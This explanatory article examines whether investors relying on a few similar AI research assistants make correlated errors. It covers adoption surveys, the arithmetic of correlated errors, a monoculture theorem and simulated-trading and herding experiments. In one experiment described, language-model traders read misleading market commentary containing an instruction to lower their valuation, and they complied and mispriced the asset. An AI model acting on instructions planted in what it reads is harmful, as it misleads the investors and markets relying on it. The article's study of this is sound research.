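# Correlated judgment when many investors rely on similar AI research assistants

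## What it means for investors' judgments to be correlated

Before buying shares in a company or funding a new one, investors have to gather information, summarise it and form a view. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many have handed part of this work to AI research assistants, which are language models, usually with search tools. A few companies supply the models behind most of these assistants. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely related ones.

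Financial regulators worry that monoculture, in which many investors rely on similar AI assistants, might lead investors into the same mistakes at the same time. This effect is hard to establish because investors often agreed with one another before they used chatbots, and often for good reasons. Here, judgments count as correlated when they agree more often than independent judgments of the same accuracy would.

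### A research task, step by step

Suppose an investor is considering buying shares in a mid-sized retailer that has just published its quarterly results. She asks a chatbot what has been happening at the company, and it runs a search and bases its answer on the pages it finds. Other people who ask the same chatbot about the retailer that day rely on the same index and ranking, so they will probably get many of the same pages. If the ranking leaves out a local newspaper's story about unpaid suppliers, all of them miss it.

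Next she asks for a summary of the earnings call, in which managers take questions from analysts. The model reduces an hour of talk to half a page and selects what to keep, so the input that investors share is already an interpretation. In a survey by the communications consultancy Brunswick Group, 46% of institutional investors were more likely to skip earnings calls and review AI summaries instead, as Axios reports in *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026).

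The investor then compares the company with its peers, and the choice of peers partly determines the result. A retailer can look cheap beside supermarkets and expensive beside department stores. Her result may match other investors' if she lets the assistant choose the peers instead of supplying her own list. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a body of the US audit profession, surveyed institutional investors for *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026). Half of them use AI to compare peers' filings and 45% regularly use it to screen investments, according to the law firm Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*. Screening is easy to overlook as a shared input because a company removed at that stage is never researched.

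Finally she asks whether to buy. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 American retail investors. Half the sample received a questionnaire that listed asking for a recommendation as an option, and 27% of the AI users in that half had done so. When the researchers tried such requests, the tools often avoided explicit advice and pointed to analysts' price targets and ratings instead. A person who wants a fresh opinion may therefore get the views of the same few brokerage analysts whom other investors already follow.

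Most use is more basic than this. The most common tasks in that survey were asking for an explanation (44% of users) and defining a financial term (41%); only 14% had compared firms or industries. People who receive the same definition of free cash flow will not hold more similar portfolios because of it.

Pass-through is the share of an assistant's lean that ends up in its user's decision. If the assistant overrates the retailer by 10% and the investor then overrates it by 4%, pass-through is 40%. Cooley reports that in the CAQ survey, 54% of respondents trust AI output but verify it, while 33% mostly or completely trust it. Verification lowers pass-through only if the check draws on information the assistant did not already use, so a second chatbot that retrieves the same press release is a poor check.

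### How many investors use these tools, and whose models

The most widely cited figure for retail investors' use of AI is 62%. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when everyone uses AI to trade* quotes a finance executive who gives the figure without naming a survey. It comes from an Investing.com press release, *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026). Investing.com, which sells AI investing tools, surveyed 938 Americans from its own user database, so every respondent already used a financial website. The 62% includes 11% who had tried AI once or twice; regular users made up 24%. InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* (2026) reports a higher figure, 78% of 2,100 people in 19 countries, from BridgeWise, which also sells AI for investors.

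A June 2026 YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample of US adults produced a very different estimate. Of the 854 respondents who invest without a current adviser, 14% use AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies, fewer than use friends and family, financial news sites or YouTube. Among the youngest adults the share was 25%. Other estimates lie in between. eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) found that 19% of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries use AI to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier. Blankespoor and colleagues found 47%, but they recruited through an online panel and through Public, a brokerage app with its own chatbot, and 41% of the AI users in their sample used it only rarely. In Britain, Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a poll conducted with the fund managers' trade body, found that 32% of adults say they are likely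 to use AI when seeking guidance, though this doesn't measure how many already do.

YouGov's figure is probably the best guide to the ordinary American who invests alone. It may still understate the effect on markets, because prices respond to trades rather than to the number of investors, and Blankespoor and colleagues found that people who trade more often are more likely to use AI.

Surveys of professional investors report higher rates of AI use. CAQ reports that 68% of institutional investors make moderate or extensive use of AI in their research. It surveyed 100 investors, each with at least $500 million under management, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026). Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) asked more narrowly about investment processes and found that 55% of 131 asset managers had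 integrated AI into at least one, while 5% gave it any authority over recommendations or trades. Substantive Research (2026) and the data platform Aiera, which both sell services to asset managers, surveyed 35 of the largest and found that 77% had rolled out a general platform such as ChatGPT or Claude across the whole firm. The broadest measure, any use of generative AI at work, gives the highest figure. The hedge fund association AIMA found that 95% of 150 fund managers used it, according to *AI in Asset Management* (2026) by the software vendor AllMind.

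Self-reports of this kind deserve some suspicion. Two thirds of CAQ's respondents said AI had improved their investment performance over the past year, while 8% of Mercer's reported a measurable improvement in returns.

The supply of AI models looks concentrated on every measure, though more so on some than others. Three quarters of the AI users in the survey by Blankespoor and colleagues had used ChatGPT for investing, against 37% for Google's Gemini and 36% for Microsoft's Copilot. Among financial firms worldwide, 76% use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which the British foreign ministry supported. In the same survey, 63% of firms run internal workflows on another company's model. An asset manager's proprietary tool may therefore run on a model that its competitors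 use too.

Estimates of chatbots' market share depend on what is counted. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for 76.85% of clicks from chatbots to websites in April 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT receives about 53% of visits to the chatbots themselves and Gemini more than a quarter.

*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as most important in the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), which adds that only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire. Cloud concentration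 is a weak guide to shared opinion, because two firms can rent the same servers and run different models on them. The more relevant figure is older and comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), in which the top three suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named.

Market share also doesn't determine how similar the answers are. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put 15 language models into the same simulated asset market. Some kept the price near the asset's fundamental value, while others inflated speculative bubbles.

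### Four reasons for the same trade

Suppose a hundred investors sell the retailer's shares in the same week. The sales could have at least four explanations, and a list of holdings would look the same under all of them.

Investors may have imitated one another, each selling after seeing the price fall or hearing that a respected fund had sold. This is herding, which includes information cascades, in which people rationally ignore their own information because the evidence from other people's earlier choices outweighs it.

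Investors' judgments may be correlated because they used a common source. For example, each might have read an AI summary that counted the same debt twice. They could then make the same error without observing one another, whereas herding requires investors to see each other's behaviour.

Investors may all sell a retailer's shares because they have learned the same true fact, such as that the retailer has lost its largest supplier. The shares are now worth less, and the selling is part of price discovery, the process by which trading moves a price towards what the asset is worth.

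Investors may also make the same decision because they share incentives. A fund manager may sell a falling stock even if she privately thinks it is cheap, because she may lose clients if she keeps it after all her rivals have sold, but won't if she sells along with them.

The right remedy depends on why investors' judgments are correlated. Hiding investors' trades from one another would weaken imitation but would not correct a faulty summary. A greater variety of AI models might help with the summary but would not change the incentives of a manager afraid of losing clients. If investors agree because they are responding to true information, no remedy is needed. Later prices can partly show whether a fall came from error or real news, since a fall caused by error tends to reverse and one caused by real news tends to last.

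Investors also shared common sources long before language models existed. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,861 people for the foundation of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. It found that investors rely most on brokers' research and tools, financial professionals, business articles and word of mouth. A quarter of investors, and 61% of those under 35, use recommendations from social media "finfluencers". An assistant that replaces a popular YouTube channel might make its users' views less alike.

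### Agreement, error and the effective number of judges

High agreement alone does not show error, because it may simply result from competence. Two analysts who each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Two people who answer by tossing coins will agree on 50%.

Suppose instead that the two analysts, still 90% accurate, agree on 90% of questions. On the 10% where they disagree, each is wrong half the time. That leaves 5% of questions on which both are wrong, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. When one errs, the other now errs half the time instead of one time in ten. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much two judges' mistakes coincide, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). In this example it is about 0.44.

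The same quantity determines how much a crowd of investors knows. Let each of N investors estimate what a company is worth. Every estimate equals the true value plus an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and any two investors' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ², divided by N², which simplifies to

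Var(average) = σ²[(1−ρ)/N + ρ].

The first term shrinks as more investors join, because their private mistakes cancel. The second term, ρσ², does not depend on N. It is the part of the error that everyone shares, so averaging cannot remove it.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would produce an average as reliable as the one the correlated group produces:

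N_eff = N/[1 + (N−1)ρ].

For 100 investors with ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. If a typical investor misjudges the company's value by 20%, the average of the 100 estimates would typically be off by 11%, compared with 2% if the investors were independent.

More investors hardly help. The denominator equals Nρ + (1−ρ), which is never smaller than Nρ, so the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

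| Error correlation ρ | 10 investors | 100 investors | 1,000 investors | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any pair of investors, reduces a thousand of them to about twenty.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applies this formula to clients of AI wealth managers. In the model, the correlation between two clients' views depends on how much of each view is personal to the client (40%), the correlation between different companies' models (0.48), and the chance that two clients use the same provider (0.66). The result is a correlation of about 0.49, which means that even a very large number of clients counts as only about 2.0 independent investors. Perfectly even competition among a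 great many providers would raise that only to 3.5, because the models would still share some of their errors. The 0.66 is disputable because Kohli treats a Statcounter series as a share of usage, whereas Statcounter counts referrals. Similarweb's traffic shares would put the chance nearer 0.35 to 0.4 and the effective number of independent investors at about 2.5, so the conclusion does not depend heavily on this figure. It depends far more on the personal share and on the correlation between models, which other researchers have measured in several ways.

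A shared tool may be worth using despite a low effective number, because it may also reduce σ. Suppose an assistant halves each investor's typical error from 20% to 10% and raises ρ to 0.3. The average of 100 investors is then off by 5.5%. If their errors were independent before, the old average was off by only 2%, so the crowd's judgment gets worse even though each investor's improves. But if ρ was already 0.2, the old average was off by 9%, so the assistant improves both individual judgments and the crowd's. Much of the disagreement about AI and herding stems from uncertainty about how much more accurate the assistants make people and how correlated people's judgments were to begin with.

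### Listed shares and private companies

The cost of a shared mistake depends on where investors make it. On a stock exchange, if users of one assistant all overrate the retailer and buy its shares, they drive the price up and make each further purchase a worse bargain. Researchers can measure this pressure as order imbalance, which is a group's purchases minus its sales, divided by its total trading. A group that buys $60 million of a share and sells $40 million has an imbalance of 0.2. An investor who notices the mistake can profit by selling to these buyers, or by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less.

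This correction is limited because short selling costs money and a crowd can stay wrong for longer than a sceptic can afford to wait. Crowding is also a danger, because when many investors hold the same positions, each one's exit depends on the others'. Even so, the correction grows stronger as the mispricing grows.

Private companies have nothing comparable. A start-up negotiates its price with a few investors every year or two and has no market price between those rounds. No one can sell the shares short, so an investor who thinks a start-up is greatly overvalued can only stay away, which leaves more optimistic investors to set the price.

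Rejecting a good company may be a worse mistake than funding a bad one, because the company may close without anyone learning that the assessment was wrong. Suppose a good company approaches ten investors, each with an even chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject it about once in a thousand cases. If they all rely wholly on the same assessment, and it has an even chance of being wrong, all ten will reject it in half of cases. Meeting more investors therefore helps a founder only to the extent that they might judge the company differently.

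Some argue that shared models will lead investors to make the same mistakes, because a flaw in a model reaches everyone who consults it. Others argue that AI reduces herding, because people who can easily examine the facts themselves have less reason to copy other investors. A third view is that investors' judgments converged long before AI, through the same analysts, credit ratings and career pressures, and that one more common source may change little.

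## The case that shared assistants make investors err together

The argument has four premises. Investors who use AI mostly rely on a handful of models. Those models tend to misjudge the same companies in the same direction. Investors act at least partly on the assistants' output. Errors that investors share do not cancel out when the market combines their judgments.

Shared errors do not cancel out, as a matter of arithmetic, and surveys give decent support to the claim that a few suppliers dominate. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much the models' errors overlap and how much they affect investors' decisions. How strong the argument is also depends on how correlated investors' errors were before they used AI assistants, which its supporters often leave out.

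### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Gensler and Bailey warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that broad adoption of deep learning, the family of techniques that includes language models, might over time make the financial system more uniform. They expected models built on the same datasets to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", as MIT Sloan's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance* recounts. They also thought that standardised chatbots giving investment advice could cause herding among clients across a whole asset class, which comes close to describing today's retail investors. Another of their reasons, quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023), was that the few people who build the models have similar backgrounds, and many trained together.

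Gensler spoke more strongly when he later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, telling Bloomberg that AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028".

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, put the case more conditionally in November 2024. It gave four reasons firms might end up with the same models and data: they copy one another's choices, popular models improve as more people use them, few products are good enough, and suppliers often keep their training data secret, so firms may share sources without knowing it. A shock could then hit the group of firms using one model "as if it were a single institution". But the FSB expected the effect on markets to be minimal if firms use language models mainly for drafting documents, educating staff and retrieving information. It also said that AI could lower correlations by helping firms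 customise their strategies.

Retrieving information may not belong on that list of harmless uses. Much of what investors ask an assistant to do is retrieval, and an investor who never sees the story about unpaid suppliers will misjudge the retailer however carefully she thinks about the rest.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) similarly describes how a flaw in a widely used model could cause many firms to misprice the same risks, and compares this with the collective mispricing of debt before 2008. It also says that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions, though AI may make markets more efficient. A year later, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy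 Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The Bank has since said that it will test for herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

Supervisors warn that AI could increase market correlations, but they have little data on whether this has begun. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and found that few of them collect any data on these correlations. By August 2026, cyber attacks had become the more prominent worry. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, its chair's letter to G20 finance ministers that month stressed those attacks, along with borrowed money and optimism about AI companies.

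Some commentators make stronger claims than the supervisors. Simonian (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a paper for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, that convergence on similar models is already creating a monoculture, and that prices could eventually stop reflecting what the underlying businesses are worth. His argument is conceptual and includes no trading data to show this is happening. The investment strategist Klement (2026) argues in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that wider use of AI makes investors act alike and markets riskier, and that switching between ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek will not help because the models learned from the same data. He bases this on a simulation study, discussed below, whose results are more mixed than he suggests.

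### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Supervisors mostly worry about what a shared flaw would do in a crisis. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions in normal conditions, even when it is more accurate than the judgment it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but the firms cannot observe it and must rely on rankings that contain errors. A firm can use either human evaluators, whose errors are independent of those at the other firm, or an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available.

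If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own ranking instead, it would often still get its first choice, and it might also find a good candidate whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

The proof requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still worth more, on average, than the second candidate on that list. It also requires that the firm that chooses second does better when the firm ahead of it is less accurate, because a less accurate firm leaves better candidates.

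U_A and U_H are the expected values of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm (A) or human evaluators (H). The expected values of the second firm's hire are U_AA, U_AH and U_HH, where the first letter is the first firm's method and the second is the second firm's.

Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators. Then U_A equals U_H, but U_AA is lower than U_AH, because the second firm does better with an independent ranking. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would therefore keep its own evaluators. Now improve the algorithm until that firm no longer cares which method it uses:

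U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.

The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. Since a more accurate rival hurts the firm that goes second, U_AH is lower than U_HH, and so

U_A + U_AA < U_H + U_HH.

The right side is the total when both firms use human evaluators. If the algorithm then improves by a tiny amount, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver.

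### An illustration with two funds and three ventures

In a hypothetical example, two funds are considering three ventures. One will earn its backer $10 million, one will earn $2 million, and one will earn nothing. Each fund must back a different venture, and a coin toss decides which fund chooses first.

An assessment either ranks the three correctly or mistakenly puts the hit last, below the dud. Each fund's own analysts make this mistake 40% of the time, independently of the other fund's analysts. An AI assistant makes it only 20% of the time, but both funds get the same answer from it.

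At best, the funds back both the hit and the modest business, for a total of $12 million. The hit goes unfunded only if both funds misjudge it, which costs $10 million. With two separate teams of analysts, this happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, so the expected total is 12 − 1.6 = $10.4 million, or $5.2 million for each fund. If both funds use the assistant, a single mistake leaves the hit unfunded. This happens in 20% of cases, so the expected total falls to $10 million.

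Each fund still has a reason to use the assistant. If its rival relies on analysts, a fund that uses the assistant expects to earn $8.4 million when it chooses first and $4.4 million when it chooses second, an average of $6.4 million. The table shows one fund's expected profit in each situation.

| This fund relies on | Rival uses its own analysts | Rival uses the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Its own analysts | $5.2m | $4.8m |
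| The assistant | $6.4m | $5.0m |

Each fund earns more with the assistant, whatever the other fund does. Both therefore adopt it, and each earns $5.0 million instead of the $5.2 million it would earn if both kept their analysts. The total is highest, at $11.2 million, when one fund uses the assistant and the other keeps its analysts, because the hit then goes unfunded in only 8% of cases.

The trap arises only if the assistant overlooks the hit between 16% and about 23% of the time. Below that range, two funds sharing the assistant would do better than two funds with their own analysts. Above it, a fund whose rival used the assistant would do better to keep its own team.

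The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan report in their own examples are mostly small too. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms can lose about 4% by sharing the algorithm. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which the loss turns a gain for the firms into a net loss, but in other cases there is no harm. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of how people rank options, sharing an algorithm has no effect beyond its accuracy. With 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. The theorem shows that harm is possible under fairly ordinary conditions, but how common it is depends on the kind of mistakes evaluators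 make.

### How well the model fits investing

Venture funding resembles the hiring model more than share trading does. A start-up raises a limited amount in each round, so one fund's investment can leave no room for another's, and a company that every fund ranks low may get nothing. Kleinberg and Raghavan name "budding entrepreneurs" among those who could be overlooked when evaluations are too alike.

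The hiring model still fits investing only loosely. It assumes that every firm must hire someone and that candidates accept any offer, but a fund can keep its money, and the founders of a sought-after company can choose among investors. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Peng and Garg (2024) found more mixed results in markets where both sides have preferences: a shared algorithm can help applicants find a suitable match, but it makes outcomes more variable, particularly for high-risk applicants.

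The model also treats the choice of method as all or nothing. Investors usually combine an assistant's answer with their own reading, and two people who phrase the question differently may get different answers. Both facts weaken the effect. The effect is also weaker if the two funds' analysts tend to make the same mistakes, because the theorem assumes that their errors are independent. In the illustration, if both teams always made the same mistakes, the hit would go unfunded in 40% of cases without the assistant and 20% with it.

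On a stock exchange the mechanism largely disappears, because two funds can both buy the retailer's shares and neither has to settle for a second choice. The second buyer pays a higher price, but the model does not include prices. For listed shares, the argument therefore has to rest on the arithmetic of correlated errors and on evidence that the AI models' errors do coincide.

### Shared components and shared failures

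Few investors use exactly the same system, even where their tools run on the same underlying model. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) examined what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, the idea that systems sharing only some of their parts still fail the same people.

Their measure compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

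H = (observed rate at which all systems fail together) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates).

A value of 1 means that joint failures are no more common than expected by chance. The two analysts in the earlier example were wrong together five times as often as expected by chance, so their H is 5. Dividing by the separate failure rates matters because bad systems often fail together even when their mistakes are unrelated.

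The researchers first varied the training data. They trained simple models to make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower was a good credit risk, using sources that included German loan records and American census data. In one version all the models learned from the same records, while in the other each model learned from different records drawn at random from the same pool. Sharing records generally produced more joint failures, with some exceptions. The models' average error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in joint failures.

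Bommasani and colleagues then varied the underlying model, with mixed results. In tests on photographs of celebrities, systems built on a shared model called CLIP failed together less than systems trained from scratch on the photographs, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the systems from picking up quirks of the small photograph collection. With both images and text, systems that trained only a final layer on top of the unchanged shared model failed together more than systems that retrained the whole model.

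These were small classifiers from before chatbots, and nobody used them to invest. If the pattern carries over, a fund that retrains a model on its own records would share fewer mistakes with its competitors than one that uses the model as sold. Funds that train on the same commercial database of deals could share mistakes even if they use different models.

### Simulated traders

The most direct test for investing is *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether language models trade alike, whether more capable models do so more, and how such similarity affects a market.

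To compare models, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios. Each scenario described a share, and the scenarios differed in the gap between the share's price and its fundamental value, its recent price trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions of it. Every model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then used a regression to remove the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value explained, which left behaviour that did not simply correct a mispricing. They measured how far this remaining behaviour moved together in each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

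Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Two factors, the pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and whether both models came from the same company, together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs. The figure was 47.5% with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. In both cases, the capability score was statistically significant but coming from the same company was not. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

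They also estimated how much of the remaining behaviour would persist after averaging across models. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. If one treats the shared behaviour as error, the ratio implies a correlation of about 0.48 and at most about 2.1 effective judges.

The second experiment was a 100-round market with a single asset. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model and the rest bought and sold at random. The price rose when purchases exceeded sales and fell when sales exceeded purchases. The researchers repeated each set-up five times and measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

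Ross and colleagues found that more AI trading brought the price closer to the true value with all three models they tried. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scored highest on the capability tests but traded most cautiously, so it corrected mispricings more slowly. They later call the outcome mixed because peak instability increased, but they give no figures for the increase.

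In the third experiment, every AI trader also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the neutral version, the remarks were generic and pointed in different directions, and AI traders still tracked the true value better than random traders did. In the misleading version, all eight said that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. Tracking error then rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times its level in a market with only random traders. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when it was misleading.

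Klement reports the rise in correlation but, as a reader pointed out in the comments, leaves out the market in which AI trading improved prices. He also takes the correlation to mean that a capable model gives the same answer whatever the market conditions. The study measured nearly the opposite, which is whether different models change their answers in the same way when conditions change.

### How much the simulations can support

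The correlation between models is weaker evidence of shared error than it looks. The regression removed only the models' response to the gap between price and value, but the scenarios also varied trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. If two models both trade less when volatility is high, their remaining behaviour is correlated, even though trading less may be sensible. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the part of a trade that the regression leaves unexplained can be well reasoned. More capable models might agree more only because they make better use of the same information. Averaging five answers also removes some of the random variation between investors who each ask once, so individual users would probably agree less than these figures suggest.

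The sample is small. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so one weak model that answers erratically could produce much of the trend. The paper's appendix lists eight models, most of them small or older, with two from each of four companies. Any seven of those eight would contain only three pairs from the same company. With so few, the test could easily miss a real effect of sharing a provider, and the advice against relying on a variety of providers is too strong for this test to support.

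The design of the market also favours the AI traders at first, because they receive a noisy estimate of the asset's true value while the random traders receive nothing. Much of an investor's work is producing such an estimate from filings and news, and an assistant might make mistakes in doing so, such as counting a debt twice. The experiment shows that language models can act on a roughly correct valuation, but it provides little evidence about whether they would arrive at one.

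The misleading commentary contained both a false rumour and an instruction to use the lower estimate. When the true value was 120, a trader who followed that instruction would have thought the asset worth between 92 and 96 and sold it at any higher price, so large errors were close to inevitable once the models complied. The experiment had no human comparison group, and people who read eight unanimous reports might have done just as badly. The market also had no informed traders who ignored the commentary and could profit from the mistake, as a short seller might in a real market. The AI traders placed their own orders, whereas an investor who consults an assistant can disregard it. Each version of the experiment ran only three times.

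Even so, all three models, which came from two companies and traded in separate markets, went wrong when they read the same false commentary. A mixture of models would probably have offered little protection, since the error came from what they read. This resembles the case where everyone's assistant retrieves the same faulty article about the retailer. Ross and colleagues did not run a market in which half of the traders read something else, which would have shown how much varied sources can help.

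## The case that AI assistants reduce herding and improve prices

An investor who has not read a company's accounts has good reason to watch what others do, because reading the filings takes days and following a fund that seems to have read them takes almost no effort. AI assistants could reduce this herding if they can go through the filings in a minute and explain what they imply, since the investor would no longer need to copy others in place of doing research. When the retailer's shares fall by 8%, she can ask the assistant what has changed at the company and may learn that nothing has.

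On this view, investors who read the same accounts correctly should agree, as they would in an efficient market, where prices reflect the available information. The only agreement that should disappear is the kind that arises because investors follow one another. If the view is right, investors with assistants should rely more on evidence and less on one another, and prices should reflect news faster.

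### How rational people come to ignore what they know

Banerjee (1992) and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that rational people can end up copying one another in an information cascade.

Suppose a start-up sells shares at a fixed price of $50. Each share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal chances. Investors decide one after another whether to buy. Each has done private research that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier investors chose but not what their research showed.

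The first investor's research is favourable. To her the shares are worth $70 on average, so she buys. The second investor's research is also favourable, and he buys too. (Had it been unfavourable, the two findings would have cancelled out. Assume that he would then have trusted his own and declined.)

The third investor's research is unfavourable, but she can infer from the two purchases that the first two findings were favourable. By Bayes' rule, each favourable finding multiplies the odds that the shares are worth $100 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, she gets

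(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3,

which is a probability of 70%. The shares are worth $70 to her in spite of her own research, so she buys.

The fourth investor learns nothing from her purchase, because she would have bought whatever her research had shown. He sees the same two informative purchases she did, reasons the same way, and buys. Everyone after him does the same, so a thousand people may invest based on two people's research.

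If the shares are worthless, the first two investors will both get favourable findings in 9% of cases and both get unfavourable ones in 49%. If their findings differ, they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The crowd settles on the wrong choice in about 16% of cases (0.09/(0.09 + 0.49)). If a hundred investors pooled their research instead, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one in ten thousand cases.

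A moving price can prevent the cascade. If everyone knows that the first two buyers had done research, their purchases push the price up to about $84. The third investor values the shares at only $70, so she sells, and the price then reflects her research too. Cascades are therefore a greater danger in a funding round with a fixed price than on a stock exchange. They can still arise on an exchange if prices adjust too slowly to what the trades reveal.

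### The Federal Reserve experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models fall into such cascades. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London.

The professionals traded in groups of eight. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and a white signal indicated 100 and a blue one 0, each with 70% accuracy. In every round, participants stated what they would do after a white signal and after a blue one. A computer then picked one of them, drew that person's signal, carried out the matching trade and adjusted the price. Because everyone answered for both colours, the researchers could see directly whether the signal changed their decisions.

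In one version of the experiment, the computer set the price as if every trader had a signal. The price moved quickly, and traders always did best by following their own signals. In the other version, the computer allowed for an 85% chance that there was no news and people were trading at random, so the price moved slowly. Two purchases would raise it from 50 to only about 58, while a trader with a blue signal should still value the asset at about 69, so copying earlier traders was sometimes profitable.

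Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They ran the experiment separately with each model and averaged the results.

| Decision | Professionals, fast price | AI agents, fast price | Professionals, slow price | AI agents, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
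| Follows one signal, abstains on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Abstains whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades against own signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded in either version. Whenever they made the same trade regardless of the signal, they were betting against the crowd.

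The professionals did not herd much either. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimate by simulation that the professionals followed the crowd regardless of their signal in about 5% of decisions when the price moved fast and 6% when it moved slowly. They abstained far more often. People and AI agents in the experiment thus differed widely in their use of private information but only slightly in how often they herded.

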